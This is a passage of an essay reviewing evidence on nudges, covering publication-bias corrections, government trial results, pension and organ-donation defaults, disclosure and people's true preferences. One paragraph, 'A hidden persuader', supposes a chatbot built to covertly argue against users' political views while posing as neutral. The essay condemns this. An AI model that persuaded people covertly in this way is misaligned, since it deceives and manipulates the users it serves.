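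Three groups of critics replied in the same journal. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, combined two kinds of correction. One estimates how much less likely a disappointing result is to be published. The other checks whether small, imprecise studies report larger effects than precise ones, as they would if small studies were published mainly when chance had inflated their results. They gave the most weight to the models that predicted the data best, and the estimated average effect fell to 0.04.

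Maier and colleagues had no evidence either way on whether nudges as a whole have an average effect, though the title of their letter is easy to misread as a finding of no effect. The data were about equally likely whether the true average was zero or not. When they used only the most precise result from each study, the average was 0.11 and the data weakly favoured a real effect. They did find evidence against an average effect for nudges that supply information, and for those that offer assistance, such as reminders. The evidence was inconclusive for nudges that change the structure of a decision, a category that includes defaults.

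In the letter *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) tried three other corrections and got averages of −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08. They were more concerned about how much the effects varied. Even assuming severe bias, the range containing 95% of the effects would extend a full standard deviation either side of 0.08, so some nudges could work very well and others badly backfire. They asked researchers to find out when nudges work instead of concentrating on the average, and named defaults as one of the few kinds that can be expected to have large effects. Andrew Gelman, who signed the letter, later stressed on his blog, StatModeling, that they had not proposed an overall average of their own.

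Bakdash and Marusich (2022), in *Left-truncated effects and overestimated meta-analytic means*, pointed out that in most areas the published effects stop abruptly at around zero, as if failed nudges had gone unpublished. Even so, nearly two-thirds of the effects were below the average, which a few very large ones had pulled up.

Such an average can combine very different interventions, as one of these very large effects shows. The psychologists Joe Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1*, looked up the food study with the largest effect in the collection (*d* = 3.08). A university cafeteria had served 50% larger portions of pasta on some days, and customers had eaten more pasta. Barbara Rolls, who ran the study, told them that it involved no nudge. The food study with the lowest effect (*d* = −0.24) had put vegetarian dishes in a separate section of a menu,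 which its researchers had expected to reduce demand for them. The average of these two results is 1.42, which is not a useful estimate for someone planning a menu.

Simmons and colleagues think the corrected averages are as meaningless as the original one. Maier and colleagues had found an average of zero for financial decisions and no sign that the effects varied. That would mean car insurance defaults have no effect, yet New Jersey and Pennsylvania had opposite defaults and most drivers in each state kept theirs. This is a good reason to distrust the correction when it is applied to such a mixed group, but it does not make the original average of 0.43 credible. Dung describes the original team's reply to the three letters as remarkably conciliatory and notes that it disputed none of the main objections.

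Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that the corrections for publication bias assume that true effects are spread symmetrically around their average. Since 91% of the published effects are positive, a symmetrical model with an average near zero implies that a great many negative results are missing. But perhaps there never were many, and most nudges have a small positive effect while a few have a large one. The published data cannot distinguish these possibilities. Among positive effects alone, Replication Index estimates a corrected average of 0.37, with a wide margin of error (0.14 to 0.60).

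That estimate is good evidence that some nudges work, but it should not reassure a planner much. The average of the positive effects would be above zero even if half of all nudges backfired, and a planner who has not yet tried a nudge does not know whether hers will backfire.

### Newer and larger reviews

Later reviews have covered far more studies without settling the matter. Luo and colleagues found an average *d* of 0.28 across 184 field trials, which measured real behaviour. One method of correcting for publication bias raised this slightly and another reduced it to zero. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026) describes a meta-analysis of 14 meta-analyses, which together covered 1,638 studies and about 30 million people. Its result also depended almost entirely on the correction. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) covered 269 meta-analyses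 and found a small average effect that remained after correction, but it included financial incentives and training as well as nudges.

| Analysis | Material | Average effect | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues | 212 publications | 0.43 | 0.31 or 0.08 |
| Maier and colleagues | The same | 0.43 | 0.04 or 0.11 |
| Szaszi and colleagues | The same | 0.43 | −0.01 to 0.08 |
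| Luo and colleagues | 184 field trials | 0.28 | 0.33 or about 0 |
| Review described in *Emotion Beyond Bias* | 14 meta-analyses | 0.27 | 0.29 or about 0 |
| Kaiser and colleagues | 269 meta-analyses, including incentives and training | 0.17 | 0.06 |

Corrections for publication bias can also be too large. If researchers test powerful nudges in small trials and weak ones in large trials, small studies will report larger effects even without publication bias, and some correction methods will remove this real difference.

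Results for particular kinds of nudge are more useful, although they too may be inflated. In Luo and colleagues' field trials, defaults had an average *d* of 0.58, compared with 0.17 for reminders and 0.16 for social-norm messages. The estimate for defaults came from only 14 trials, and the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 0.17 to 1.00. The true average for social-norm messages could be zero, which fits the mixed results with hotel towels.

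Effects can vary widely even among nudges with the same purpose. *Enhancing goals of care discussions* (2026) pooled 37 studies of nudges that prompt clinicians to talk with patients about their goals for treatment. On average, these nudges multiplied the odds of such a conversation by about four, though none of the randomised trials had a low risk of bias. But the effect a hospital could expect from a new nudge ranged from cutting the odds by more than half to multiplying them by 47. Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues argue that researchers should therefore test why a nudge works, to tell whether it will work elsewhere.

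### Published trials and government trials

The best way to deal with missing studies is to use a complete set of trials. For *RCTs to Scale* (2020), the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos obtained the complete records of two American nudge units, one working with federal agencies and the other mainly with cities. Most of the trials had never been published. They excluded some, such as those without a clear control group or a yes-or-no outcome, which left 126 randomised trials covering 23 million people. They compared these with 26 published trials chosen by the same rules.

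| | Published trials | Nudge-unit trials |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect | 8.7 percentage points | 1.4 percentage points |
| Rate without the nudge | 26.0% | 17.2% |
| Typical number of people given each nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Smallest effect a typical trial could reliably detect | 6.3 points | 0.8 points |

The last two rows explain much of the first. Suppose a nudge really raises the rate by 1.4 points. A trial with a few hundred people will usually miss an effect that small, and will find a statistically significant one only if chance exaggerates it. A trial with 10,000 people will often find the effect at about its true size. If researchers and journals then favour significant results, the small trials that are published will mostly be those in which chance exaggerated the effect.

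DellaVigna and Linos found strong signs of selective publication. Among published trials, those whose best result was just statistically significant were over four times as common as those whose best result just missed significance. They estimate that a trial with no significant result had a one-in-ten chance of being written up and published. Correcting for this reduced the average published effect from 8.7 percentage points to about 3.2, though with a wide margin of error. The published trials with large samples found effects of about one point, similar to those in the nudge units' trials.

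In the final version of their paper, DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap between academic and nudge-unit results to selective publication made worse by small samples. Most of the remainder comes from differences between the nudges. Academics more often met people in person or redesigned the choice itself, while the nudge units mostly sent letters and emails. Having academics on the team made no apparent difference, since the government trials they helped run had an average effect of only one percentage point.

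In such a small collection, a single study can change the average considerably. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn point out an example on their blog, Data Colada. In one of the published experiments, researchers told shoppers that organic bananas cost the same as ordinary ones, and reported that the organic share rose from 25% to 76%, but shoppers were not randomly assigned to the comparison group. Without that paper, the published average falls from 8.7 points to 6.4.

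The government figure may also be slightly too high. A complete list of trials prevents anyone from hiding a whole trial, but researchers could still have chosen which outcomes to emphasise. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research*, found that a model with some selective reporting fitted the results better than one without it, though they call this suggestive, not conclusive. Of the 32 federal unit plans they compared with final reports, 28 did not specify a sample size.

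The figure of 1.4 percentage points probably understates what nudging can achieve. DellaVigna and Linos excluded the one trial that changed a default, which agencies rarely had the power to do. An agency that tests three letters can also keep only the best one. Even 1.4 points is worth having when it costs almost nothing. If a city rewords a letter it was already going to send to 100,000 people, an effect of that size means 1,400 more of them will do what it asks.

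Before the results came out, DellaVigna and Linos asked people to predict the nudge units' average effect. The median guess was four percentage points, while people who ran nudges professionally guessed 1.95. Experience running nudges seems to have prepared people to predict the effect better than reading journals did.

### From the choice to the outcome

Defaults are the main exception to this record of small effects, and automatic pension enrolment is the best-known example. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea (2001) studied a large American company that began to enrol new employees unless they declined. Under the new rule, 86% took part, compared with 49% of employees hired the year before. Correcting for publication bias would not eliminate a difference of 37 percentage points.

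But the purpose of a pension scheme is to provide money in retirement, and the default contribution was only 3% of pay. If 37 more people in every hundred contribute 3%, average saving rises by about 1.1% of pay, and by less if others who would have chosen a higher rate stay at the default.

Much of that gain is later lost. Employees who have to sign up themselves often do so eventually, so the difference between the two groups shrinks. Many people change jobs, sometimes before they are entitled to keep their employer's contributions, and many withdraw their savings when they leave. James Choi and colleagues (2024) accounted for this in *Smaller than We Thought?*, a study of nine American schemes. They estimate that automatic enrolment raises saving by 0.6% of income in the long run. Raising contributions automatically each year, as in the later versions of Save More Tomorrow, adds only another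 0.3%, because many employees opt out of the increases.

For someone who earns $50,000, 0.6% is $300 a year. That is a respectable gain from changing a form, but it is not enough to retire on. It is also far less than the first trial of Save More Tomorrow might suggest. Volunteers in that trial almost quadrupled their savings rate, but the trial did not track what happened to their money after they left the company.

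With organ donation, too, the effect shrinks between choice and outcome. For *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine that they had moved to a new state and had to decide whether to be donors. When they had to opt in, 42% did so, and when they were donors unless they opted out, 82% remained donors. National consent rates differed even more, from 12% in Germany, where people had to opt in, to over 99% in Austria, where the law presumed consent.

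Consent under an opt-out law, however, may mean only that somebody never filled in a form. Johnson and Goldstein also compared actual donors across countries and found a much smaller difference, with about 16 donors per million people under opt-out laws and 14 under opt-in laws. Even that difference may not be due to the default, because countries also differ in many other ways, such as how their hospitals find donors.

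Comparing the same country before and after a change in the law avoids some of this difficulty. Mattea Dallacker and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates*, did this for Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales, and found no significant increase in the number of deceased donors. Five countries are too few to rule out a modest benefit, but the result is far below what the gap between Germany and Austria might have suggested.

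This is because a default controls only one step in organ donation. A donor has to die in circumstances that leave the organs usable, usually in hospital. Staff have to identify the donor in time, a surgical team has to be available, and in many countries doctors still ask the family. Relatives can learn what the dead person wanted from a signed card, but they can infer very little from the absence of an opt-out form. A default that produces many more registered donors may therefore also make each registration less persuasive to relatives who make the final decision.

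*Emotion Beyond Bias* distinguishes behaviour that lasts once chosen, such as joining a pension, from behaviour that people must keep producing, such as saving enough over a whole career. A nudge that acts at one moment should work better on the first kind, though nobody has yet sorted the existing trials this way to check. Repeated nudges can create a habit. When companies stop sending households reports on their energy use, the reports' effect fades by only 10% to 20% a year.

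### Whether weak effects count against nudging

If nudges achieve less than people thought, they may also be harder to justify. The simpler of Dung's two reasons is that a less effective policy gives worse value for money. He admits this is not decisive, because many nudges are so cheap that a small benefit covers the cost.

His second reason is that the benefits of a nudge shrink faster than whatever is morally wrong with it. Imagine an employer who nudges 1,000 people. Each person who changes course gains one unit of benefit. Suppose the attempt to influence people without their noticing counts as 20 units of wrong however it turns out, and each person it succeeds with adds 0.3 units:

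| People influenced | Benefit | Wrong | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87 | 87 | 20 + 26.1 = 46.1 | +40.9 |
| 14 | 14 | 20 + 4.2 = 24.2 | −10.2 |

The units are invented, and few philosophers would add up wrongs so neatly, but the example shows that the argument works only if part of the wrong does not depend on whether the nudge succeeds. Without the fixed 20 units, the benefit and the wrong would shrink together, and the nudge would be as easy to justify as before.

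Dung imagines an opponent who argues that a weaker influence is easier to resist and so less manipulative, and that the new evidence should therefore make critics of nudging less worried. He answers by going through the usual moral complaints. Making a nudge weaker does not make it less hidden. A doctor who owes her patient the whole truth has failed him even if her wording did not affect his decision. The complaint that nudges distract governments from stronger policies does not depend on how well nudges work either. Other complaints, such as that nudges impose the government's values or fail to respect people's reason, could be about the attempt to influence people or about its success. Dung thinks they are partly about each, since trying to get round people's reason would still be somewhat disrespectful even if the nudge was bound to fail, but he accepts that somebody could reasonably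 disagree.

His answer is convincing about the surgeon. If she says "90% survive" to get her patient's consent, she has treated him as someone to be managed, even if he had already decided to have the operation. His answer is much less convincing about a text message that reminds the patient of his appointment. There is nothing wrong with trying to remind him, so a reminder that hardly works is just a small benefit. The nudge units mostly tested reminders, simpler forms and reworded letters, so the evidence of weak effects is strongest for the nudges that critics mind least. Defaults, which critics mind more, still change what a great many people do.

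The opponent's reply also confuses a small average effect with a weak effect on each person. An average effect of 1.4 percentage points could mean that the nudge changed what 14 people in 1,000 did and had no effect on the other 986. If those 14 were the people least able to resist, a possibility that Schmidt and Engelen raise, the nudge affected them strongly even though its average effect was small.

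Pensions and organ donation support Dung's argument better than the nudge units' results do. In both cases the benefits have turned out smaller, but the influence on people's choices is still strong, so the reply that a weaker influence manipulates less does not apply. An employer who defended automatic enrolment by citing 37 extra savers in every hundred must now defend it by citing an extra 0.6% of income, although the default influences Carla as much as before. That benefit may still be enough if he explains the scheme and makes it easy to leave, but it is harder to see how it could excuse an employer who hides the form among a dozen others.

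## Does telling people about a nudge remove the objection?

An employer who stops hiding the pension form still has to decide how much to tell his staff. de Ridder and colleagues distinguish four things that he could disclose about the default:

| What he discloses | What the form might say |
|---|---|
| Presence | We have already ticked the box for joining |
| Mechanism | People tend to stay with whichever box is ticked |
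| Purpose | We ticked it so that more of you would save for retirement |
| Source | The finance director chose this setting |

Ben took the default as advice, so he learns little from hearing that the box was ticked in advance unless he also hears who ticked it. Once he knows it was the finance director, he can ask what she knows about pensions and whether the fund pays her a commission. De Ridder and colleagues describe experiments in which a default selection of university courses worked better when participants learned that the administration had set it. This is what we would expect if participants were treating the default as advice.

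### Public policies and visible nudges

Thaler and Sunstein's own safeguard requires less than any of these notices, because a government can be willing to defend a policy without telling anybody about it. In *Nudge* they adopt the political philosopher John Rawls's publicity principle, which forbids a government to choose a policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend to its citizens. Their practical reason is that a government caught with an indefensible policy will be embarrassed. They also object that such a government treats its citizens as tools.

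Bovens distinguishes announcing a general policy (type transparency) from making each instance of it detectable (token transparency). If a health ministry announces that hospital cafeterias will arrange their food to encourage healthy eating, the policy has type transparency, but a diner may have no idea which dishes the staff have moved. The arrangement has token transparency if a watchful diner could identify those dishes while at the counter.

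Thaler and Sunstein come close to the stricter standard when they discuss subliminal advertising. They ask whether a government could use it if it announced this first, and they tend to think not, because people still couldn't see or monitor the messages. Hansen and Jespersen (2013) reply in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* that this reasoning would also rule out nudges that Thaler and Sunstein like, such as the stripes on Lake Shore Drive in Chicago that make drivers feel they are speeding up as they approach a dangerous curve.

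Hansen and Jespersen would instead set different requirements for different nudges. They ask whether a nudge changes behaviour by getting people to reflect or by acting on their automatic behaviour, and whether they could reasonably be expected to work out its purpose and method from the nudge itself.

| | Transparent | Not transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective | "Look right" painted on a London street | A doctor words the risks to favour one treatment |
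| Automatic | An airline plays relaxing music during boarding | A cafeteria brings in smaller plates so that people eat less |

In "Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice", Hansen and Jespersen regard only non-transparent nudges as manipulation in the ordinary sense of underhand influence. For relaxing music played while passengers board a plane, they think the publicity principle and an easy way to complain are enough. But they think an employer who brings in smaller plates should actively tell staff what he is doing and why.

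Transparent nudges can still be hard to avoid, as Hansen and Jespersen accept. When Philadelphia put illusions of speed bumps on a stretch of road, average speed fell from 38 to 23 miles per hour within a month. Drivers could tell the bumps were fake once they had passed them, but by then they had already braked.

Defaults are hard to place in the grid. Hansen and Jespersen count double-sided printing as transparent, because people notice the result, and automatic registration of organ donors as hidden, but they treat both as relying on automatic thinking. Yet Carla spent an evening thinking about her pension, and the default still influenced her. The grid therefore works better for judging a particular use of a nudge than for classifying whole techniques.

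### Do nudges work only in the dark?

Bovens predicted that nudges will be less effective the easier each one is to detect. If he is right, the employer has to choose between a default that works and one that respects his staff. This worry influenced a House of Lords committee in 2011. It concluded that telling people directly about a nudge was ethically better, but that it was enough if a perceptive person could spot the nudge, especially as fuller openness might make it less effective.

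In *Warning*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) tested the prediction with advance directives, the documents in which people say what treatment they want if they become too ill to decide. Carnegie Mellon alumni and New York Times readers, with an average age of about 50, filled in a hypothetical directive covering five treatments, including dialysis and feeding tubes. Some forms had the answers already ticked to accept treatment that would prolong life, and others had them ticked to decline it for the sake of comfort.

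Half the participants read beforehand that their form would have answers already ticked, and that another group's form would have the opposite ones ticked. The rest read this only after finishing. Everyone then filled in a second form with nothing ticked. The table gives the average share who chose comfort over each treatment:

| When people chose | Comfort was the default | Prolonging life was the default | Gap |
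|---|---|---|---|
| Before any warning | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 points |
| After a warning, on the ticked form | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 points |
| Warned only after the first form, choosing again on a blank one | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 points |

In Loewenstein and colleagues' study, the default clearly worked without secrecy, but its effect was about two-fifths smaller among people who had been warned. With a warning, the effect was statistically significant for only one of the five treatments and for the average of all five. Their conclusion that policymakers can be open about defaults with little loss of effect is therefore generous.

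Hendrik Bruns and colleagues reached a similar result in 2018, in laboratory experiments in Germany and the Netherlands. Participants faced a default contribution to a climate protection fund, and one of the notices told them the default was meant to encourage higher contributions. *Transparent by choice* (Paunov, Vogel and colleagues, 2022) cites this study among several that found no sign of disclosure weakening a default.

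Paunov and colleagues then asked whether it matters why the choice architect discloses a nudge. In two online experiments, people chose how long a study to take part in, with the 11–13 minute category preselected. The pay was the same for every length, so a shorter study was a better deal. Some people saw a notice that explained the purpose of the default and was presented as either required by law or voluntary.

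| Notice | Kept the default, first experiment | Kept the default, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation of the purpose | 61% | 44% |
| Explanation required by law | 57% | 53% |
| Voluntary explanation | 94% | 71% |

The voluntary notice was also more eye-catching in the first experiment, so the second experiment is the fairer test. In earlier studies by the same team, people who read a voluntary explanation thought whoever set the default was more sincere, and this partly explained why they complied. Candour may therefore influence people in its own right, much as a small gift does. An employer could explain a default out of respect for staff, or because he has read that explanations raise enrolment.

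*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) pooled 117 effects from 23 publications. On average, transparent nudges changed behaviour slightly more than covert ones did, by 0.12 on a scale much like Cohen's *d*. Two corrections for publication bias reduced this advantage to about zero, while a third raised it to 0.40. The advantage also disappeared in the studies that compared both kinds of nudge with no nudge. Some notices had asked participants to help the researchers, so they combined disclosure with a request. The evidence gives little reason to think that disclosure strengthens a nudge, but it doesn't support Bovens's prediction that disclosure weakens one either.

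The evidence is too thin to say much about nudges other than defaults, because defaults account for 103 of the 117 effects. Only nine of the effects on behaviour came from nudges that supply information, and their average was slightly negative (−0.06, with a plausible range from −0.19 to 0.06). Defaults may also be unusually robust to disclosure, because keeping one still saves effort after people have noticed it, whereas a diner who learns why her plate is small can go back for more.

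Nearly all of these experiments took place online or in laboratories, with little at stake. The meta-analysis includes two field tests from *Cueing healthier alternatives for take-away* (Cheung, Gillebaart and colleagues, 2019), which studied three nudges: making healthy food easier to reach, making it stand out, and saying that other people choose it. Disclosure made almost no difference in those two tests (0.02). This is reassuring only to the extent that the nudges worked, since disclosure can't weaken a nudge that has no effect.

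Celis, Dirix and colleagues (2025), in *Defaults at Work*, had adjustable desks in a Belgian government office raised to standing height every night. The share of observations in which staff were standing rose from 1.8% to 4.9%. When the researchers later explained the scheme by email and raised the desks again, the figure reached 11.3%. But the open version always came second, and it added a sign on each desk asking people to leave it at standing height. The request or the earlier practice could account for much of the further increase.

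### A hidden persuader

Secrecy matters in persuasion too, though in a different way. In two experiments with 19,145 people, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that language models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements (*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*). A company could build such a model into a chatbot that covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Users who took it for a neutral assistant would have no reason to discount what it told them, and they could fairly complain about the concealment even if their opinions hardly changed.

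An experiment comparing this chatbot with an openly persuasive one would test hidden persuasion, not nudges as such. The chatbot would use arguments to change people's opinions, whereas a default changes what happens when people do nothing. Ann could stay in her pension scheme for thirty years without forming any opinion of it.

### What disclosure achieves

Disclosure answers the charge of secrecy. If manipulation is hidden influence, an employer who clearly explains his default is no longer manipulating the staff who read the explanation. Disclosure can also restrain a choice architect even if most people respond as before. An employer who picked an expensive fund for the commission would have to admit his purpose or lie about it, and one attentive employee could object. Paunov and colleagues warn that openness may not help commercial or political defaults whose purpose conflicts with people's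 interests, but if disclosure makes such defaults fail, that counts in favour of disclosure.

Telling people about a nudge does less to answer the objection that it steers them by irrelevant factors. Loewenstein's participants had read that other people's forms had the opposite answers ticked, so they had little reason to treat the ticks on their own forms as a recommendation. The ticks still moved their choices by almost ten points. Supporters of nudging welcome this as proof that a default can be both honest and effective, but it also means that the warning only partly protected people from an influence they had little reason to follow.

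Having a firm view may protect people better than a warning does. When the same participants stated their overall goal for care, more than three-quarters chose comfort, and the default made no difference with or without a warning. This protection is uncertain, though, because defaults did strongly affect the overall goals of seriously ill patients completing real directives.

Failing to resist a disclosed influence is not always a mistake. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies. Labelling a message as written by AI made it no less persuasive, although most people believed the label. Those readers may have rightly judged that knowing who wrote an argument doesn't make it better or worse, but this explanation doesn't extend to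 a pre-ticked box, which gives people no argument to judge.

Telling people about a nudge also doesn't remove the pressure it puts on them. Suppose a man gets a letter saying that his neighbours have paid their tax, and he pays because he is ashamed to be the only one on his street who hasn't. He already knows what the letter is for, and adding a line about the psychology of social norms would not make him less ashamed.

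We also can't tell from people's own reports whether a nudge respects them. De Ridder and colleagues describe a study in which people who imagined a nudge expected it to harm their autonomy, while others who encountered it reported no such loss. Bruns and colleagues similarly found no clear effect of disclosure on how people felt about a nudge or its source. This should reassure an employer who fears that disclosing a nudge will annoy his staff, but it doesn't show that the nudge respects them, since Carla would also have said that she decided freely.

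Of the three employees, disclosure helps Ben most. Ann never reads the notice, and Carla may read it and still be swayed. The surgeon could tell her patient why she is quoting only the survival rate, but it would be simpler to give him both figures.

### Adding a prompt to reflect

Banerjee and John (2021), in *Nudge plus*, propose a remedy that requires more of people than reading a notice. A nudge plus combines a nudge with an active prompt to reflect, either built into the nudge or delivered separately before or after it. They argue that only giving people the opportunity to reflect is not enough. In one example, a person who wants to lose weight gets a healthy meal by default, along with a pledge that leads her to think about later meals, including the risk that she will reward herself by bingeing. In an earlier version of the paper, Banerjee and John (2020) imagine a cafeteria that puts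 fruit by the tills and has customers answer a push-button survey while they wait.

This should make the nudge noticeable to everyone it reaches, not only to watchful people. Banerjee and John say that nobody has yet shown this approach to be more efficient than an ordinary nudge. They also accept that people who reflect may decide against what the policymaker wanted, so a fall in take-up would not necessarily mean that the policy had failed.

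The prompt can steer people too. A pledge draws on the same wish to be consistent that made Palo Alto residents accept a huge sign after a small one, so a dieter may keep to it because she signed it rather than because she still agrees with it. A general instruction to think carefully would probably do little for Carla, since it barely weakened the default in van Gestel's experiment with the imaginary flat. There is better evidence for asking her to write down the case for leaving the scheme before the case for staying.

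## Can a choice architect know what people want?

Thaler and Sunstein want nudges to make people better off "as judged by themselves", so if a prompt to reflect leads a dieter to turn down the healthy meal, it is for the dieter to judge whether the policy has failed. In *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, the economist Robert Sugden (2016) quotes Thaler's complaint that critics keep missing this point, and his insistence that he and Sunstein only want to reduce what people would themselves call errors. A choice architect who follows this standard has to find out what people's own judgement is. This is hardest with the people a nudge is most likely to influence, because their choices depend on how the options are arranged.

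### Cake or fruit

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) imagine a cafeteria customer called Joe. He takes the cream cake when it is at the front of the counter and the fruit when the fruit is at the front. Each time he would pay slightly more for the one he picked, so he isn't indifferent. The cafeteria's director can't learn which he prefers by watching him, because he has chosen each at different times. Asking him at the till won't help either if he is content with whatever is on his tray.

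Inconsistent choices suggest a mistake but don't show which choice was wrong. In an experiment on the endowment effect, students who had just received a coffee mug would sell it for a median of $7.12, while students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. Either the owners may have asked too much or the others may have valued the mug too little.

Thaler and Sunstein's view of error suggests that the director should work out what Joe would take if he had full attention, information and self-control and could think without limit, then arrange the counter so that Joe takes it. Infante and colleagues call this method preference purification, because it removes the effects of people's mistakes and treats what is left as their true preference.

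The method works well in some cases. Energy companies may sell the same product at different prices, and customers often fail to find the cheapest deal because the tariffs are complicated. We can safely assume they would rather pay less. But this case is easy because price ranks the deals regardless of anyone's opinion of them, and no similar measure ranks cake and fruit.

To test the method on Joe, Infante and colleagues invent SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows exactly how much the fruit would benefit his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But he can't work out from these facts how much pleasure is worth how much health, and there may be no formula for it. If his reasons don't settle the choice and he feels drawn to whichever dish is in front, he makes no error by taking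 it. He would then behave just like Joe, so the director would learn nothing from him.

Even if a truly rational person would settle on a preference and keep to it, SuperReasoner would have to make that preference up, perhaps arbitrarily, and there is no reason to think the ordinary Joe had it all along.

Infante and colleagues argue that purification assumes Joe is a rational agent with complete and consistent preferences, inside a faulty psychological shell that distorts what the agent wants. They find no support for this assumption in psychology. Slow thinking, the obvious candidate for the inner agent, need not have its own preferences about everything on the counter, because it evolved later than fast thinking and mostly helps when fast thinking runs into difficulty.

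Defenders of purification don't need the inner agent if they say that purified preferences are the ones Joe ought to have, given his underlying desires. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, replies that vague desires can fit more than one set of consistent preferences. She imagines someone choosing between a small flat with a short commute and a large one close to nature with a long commute. This person prefers the first after an annoying journey, and the second after seeing beautiful pictures of nature in the estate agent's office. Rationality may require a settled preference, but it doesn't determine which one. A planner who declares one flat to be the true preference has therefore chosen for the person. Thoma warns that planners are likely to do this according to their own values, for example by assuming that people who take the sugary snack really want the healthy one.

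This objection defeats a precise account of what Joe wants for lunch, but it doesn't count against every nudge. Thoma describes a more cautious method, proposed by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. It sets aside choices based on a clear mistake, such as a false belief, and then ranks two options only if people choose the same one in every setting. The method yields no recommendation about Joe's cake, but Thoma notes that it does yield some about pension defaults.

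### The exchange between Sugden and Sunstein

Sugden thinks that Thaler and Sunstein sometimes mean something simpler by "as judged by themselves". When guests at a dinner party were eating cashew nuts too fast, Thaler took the bowl away, and they thanked him. They evidently already thought that they should stop, so nobody has to work out what perfectly rational guests would have wanted. Sugden accepts the standard in such cases but doubts that they are common. A man who has eaten fatty food for years, sure that his diet is sensible, is following his own judgement. Experts may know that he is wrong, but if they nudge him towards salad, they are replacing his judgement with theirs.

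Sugden also imagines asking Jane, an overweight customer who knows the dietary advice and usually takes the cake anyway, to pick the statement that best explains why. One option is that she always resolves to avoid cake and then can't resist it. Others are that living to a great age doesn't appeal to her, that she will eat better when she is a few years older, or that her grandparents were fat and lived long lives. Sugden guesses that few people would pick the first option, though he didn't run the survey. If the other answers contain errors, Jane wouldn't recognise them.

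Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, replies with three imaginary people of his own. Luke has heart disease and sometimes forgets his medicine, so he is glad of his doctor's text messages. Edna thinks joining her university's pension plan is a terrific idea but has never got round to it, and is pleased when the university enrols her. Ted wishes he had never started smoking, and gives up when the government puts frightening pictures on the packets. All three wanted the result before anyone nudged them, much as a driver chooses the destination before a GPS suggests a route.

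To find out how common Ted's problem is, Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any self-control issue, and 70% said they did. In a 2017 reply with the same title, *Better off, as judged by themselves*, Sugden objects that the question covered every part of life and any problem "large or small". It also opened with the statement that many other people believe they have such an issue, which is itself a nudge. He would prefer to count how many people use devices that restrain them, such as the "panic button" that lets online gamblers lock themselves out of their accounts. At one British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, users locked about 3,000 accounts a week.

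That is roughly one account in 900 each week, which is hard to interpret without knowing how many users gamble more than they want to. Sugden's test is better than Sunstein's because it measures what people do, but it has the opposite bias. Pressing the button takes some self-control, so the count leaves out gamblers who wish they could stop but can't bring themselves to press it.

Sunstein also cites surveys in which large majorities in several countries, including the United States, Germany and Australia, approve of nudges towards healthy living. Sugden answers that people may approve because they think nudges are good for others, and put up with a little nudging themselves in return. Even if someone does want help with his diet, it doesn't follow that he wants fruit today.

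Sunstein admits that his standard is harder to apply to people with no settled preference. Mary is happy with the cheap, basic health insurance she gets by default, but would have been equally happy if the default had been an expensive, comprehensive plan. Thomas is unsure about an operation and will follow whichever advice his doctor gives, as long as the doctor stresses what he could lose by ignoring it. He is in much the same position as the surgeon's patient. Whatever the choice architect does, Mary and Thomas will say they are better off.

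Sunstein thinks later approval is still a useful test, because it rules out any nudge whose results people dislike. To choose between the nudges that pass, he suggests finding out what informed people usually select when they have to choose actively, or studying people's welfare directly.

Later approval is the weakest of these tests. Sugden points out that Thomas's preference may still depend on what he has just read. If he agrees to the operation and then, shortly before surgery, looks at a medical website that stresses the risks, he may wish he had refused. It is unclear which of his later opinions counts as his own judgement. Sunstein himself is uneasy about approval that the choice architect has produced, and cites the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the hero has learned to love Big Brother.

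Informed choice is a better test when people lack information. If diners choose differently once they see the calories on a menu, their earlier choices were probably a poor guide to what they wanted. This test won't settle Joe's case, because SuperReasoner had all the information and still took whatever was in front. Sunstein accepts that a busy diner with no bias might do the same. Studying welfare directly could show that the comprehensive plan leaves people like Mary healthier but poorer. Somebody would then have to decide how much money the extra health is worth, and if Mary has no view, that person's judgement will replace hers.

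### When active choosing beats a default

A choice architect who asks people to choose does not need to know what each of them wants. This advantage matters more when people's wants differ widely. Schmidt and Engelen point out that people in diverse societies have very different aims, and that defaults can be especially powerful when people lack information and the choice is confusing. A default that suits most employees can therefore harm those who have good reasons to opt out but never do.

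Suppose 100 employees could join a pension scheme. Joining would make some of them $300 a year better off. It would make the others $300 worse off, because they have expensive debts to pay first. If the employer enrols everyone by default, those who benefit all stay, but only half of those it harms opt out. If he makes everyone tick yes or no, each employee spends time worth $20 on the decision, and some tick the wrong box. The table gives the total gain to the staff in the first year:

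| Policy | 80 benefit, 20 lose | 60 benefit, 40 lose |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolment by default | $21,000 | $12,000 |
| Active choice, 5% choose wrongly | $20,500 | $14,500 |
| Active choice, 20% choose wrongly | $16,000 | $10,000 |

The default does slightly better when most employees have the same needs, but active choosing does better when their needs differ more, provided they understand the decision. If one in five gets it wrong, the default does better again, so an employer who wants staff to choose for themselves has to explain the choice well.

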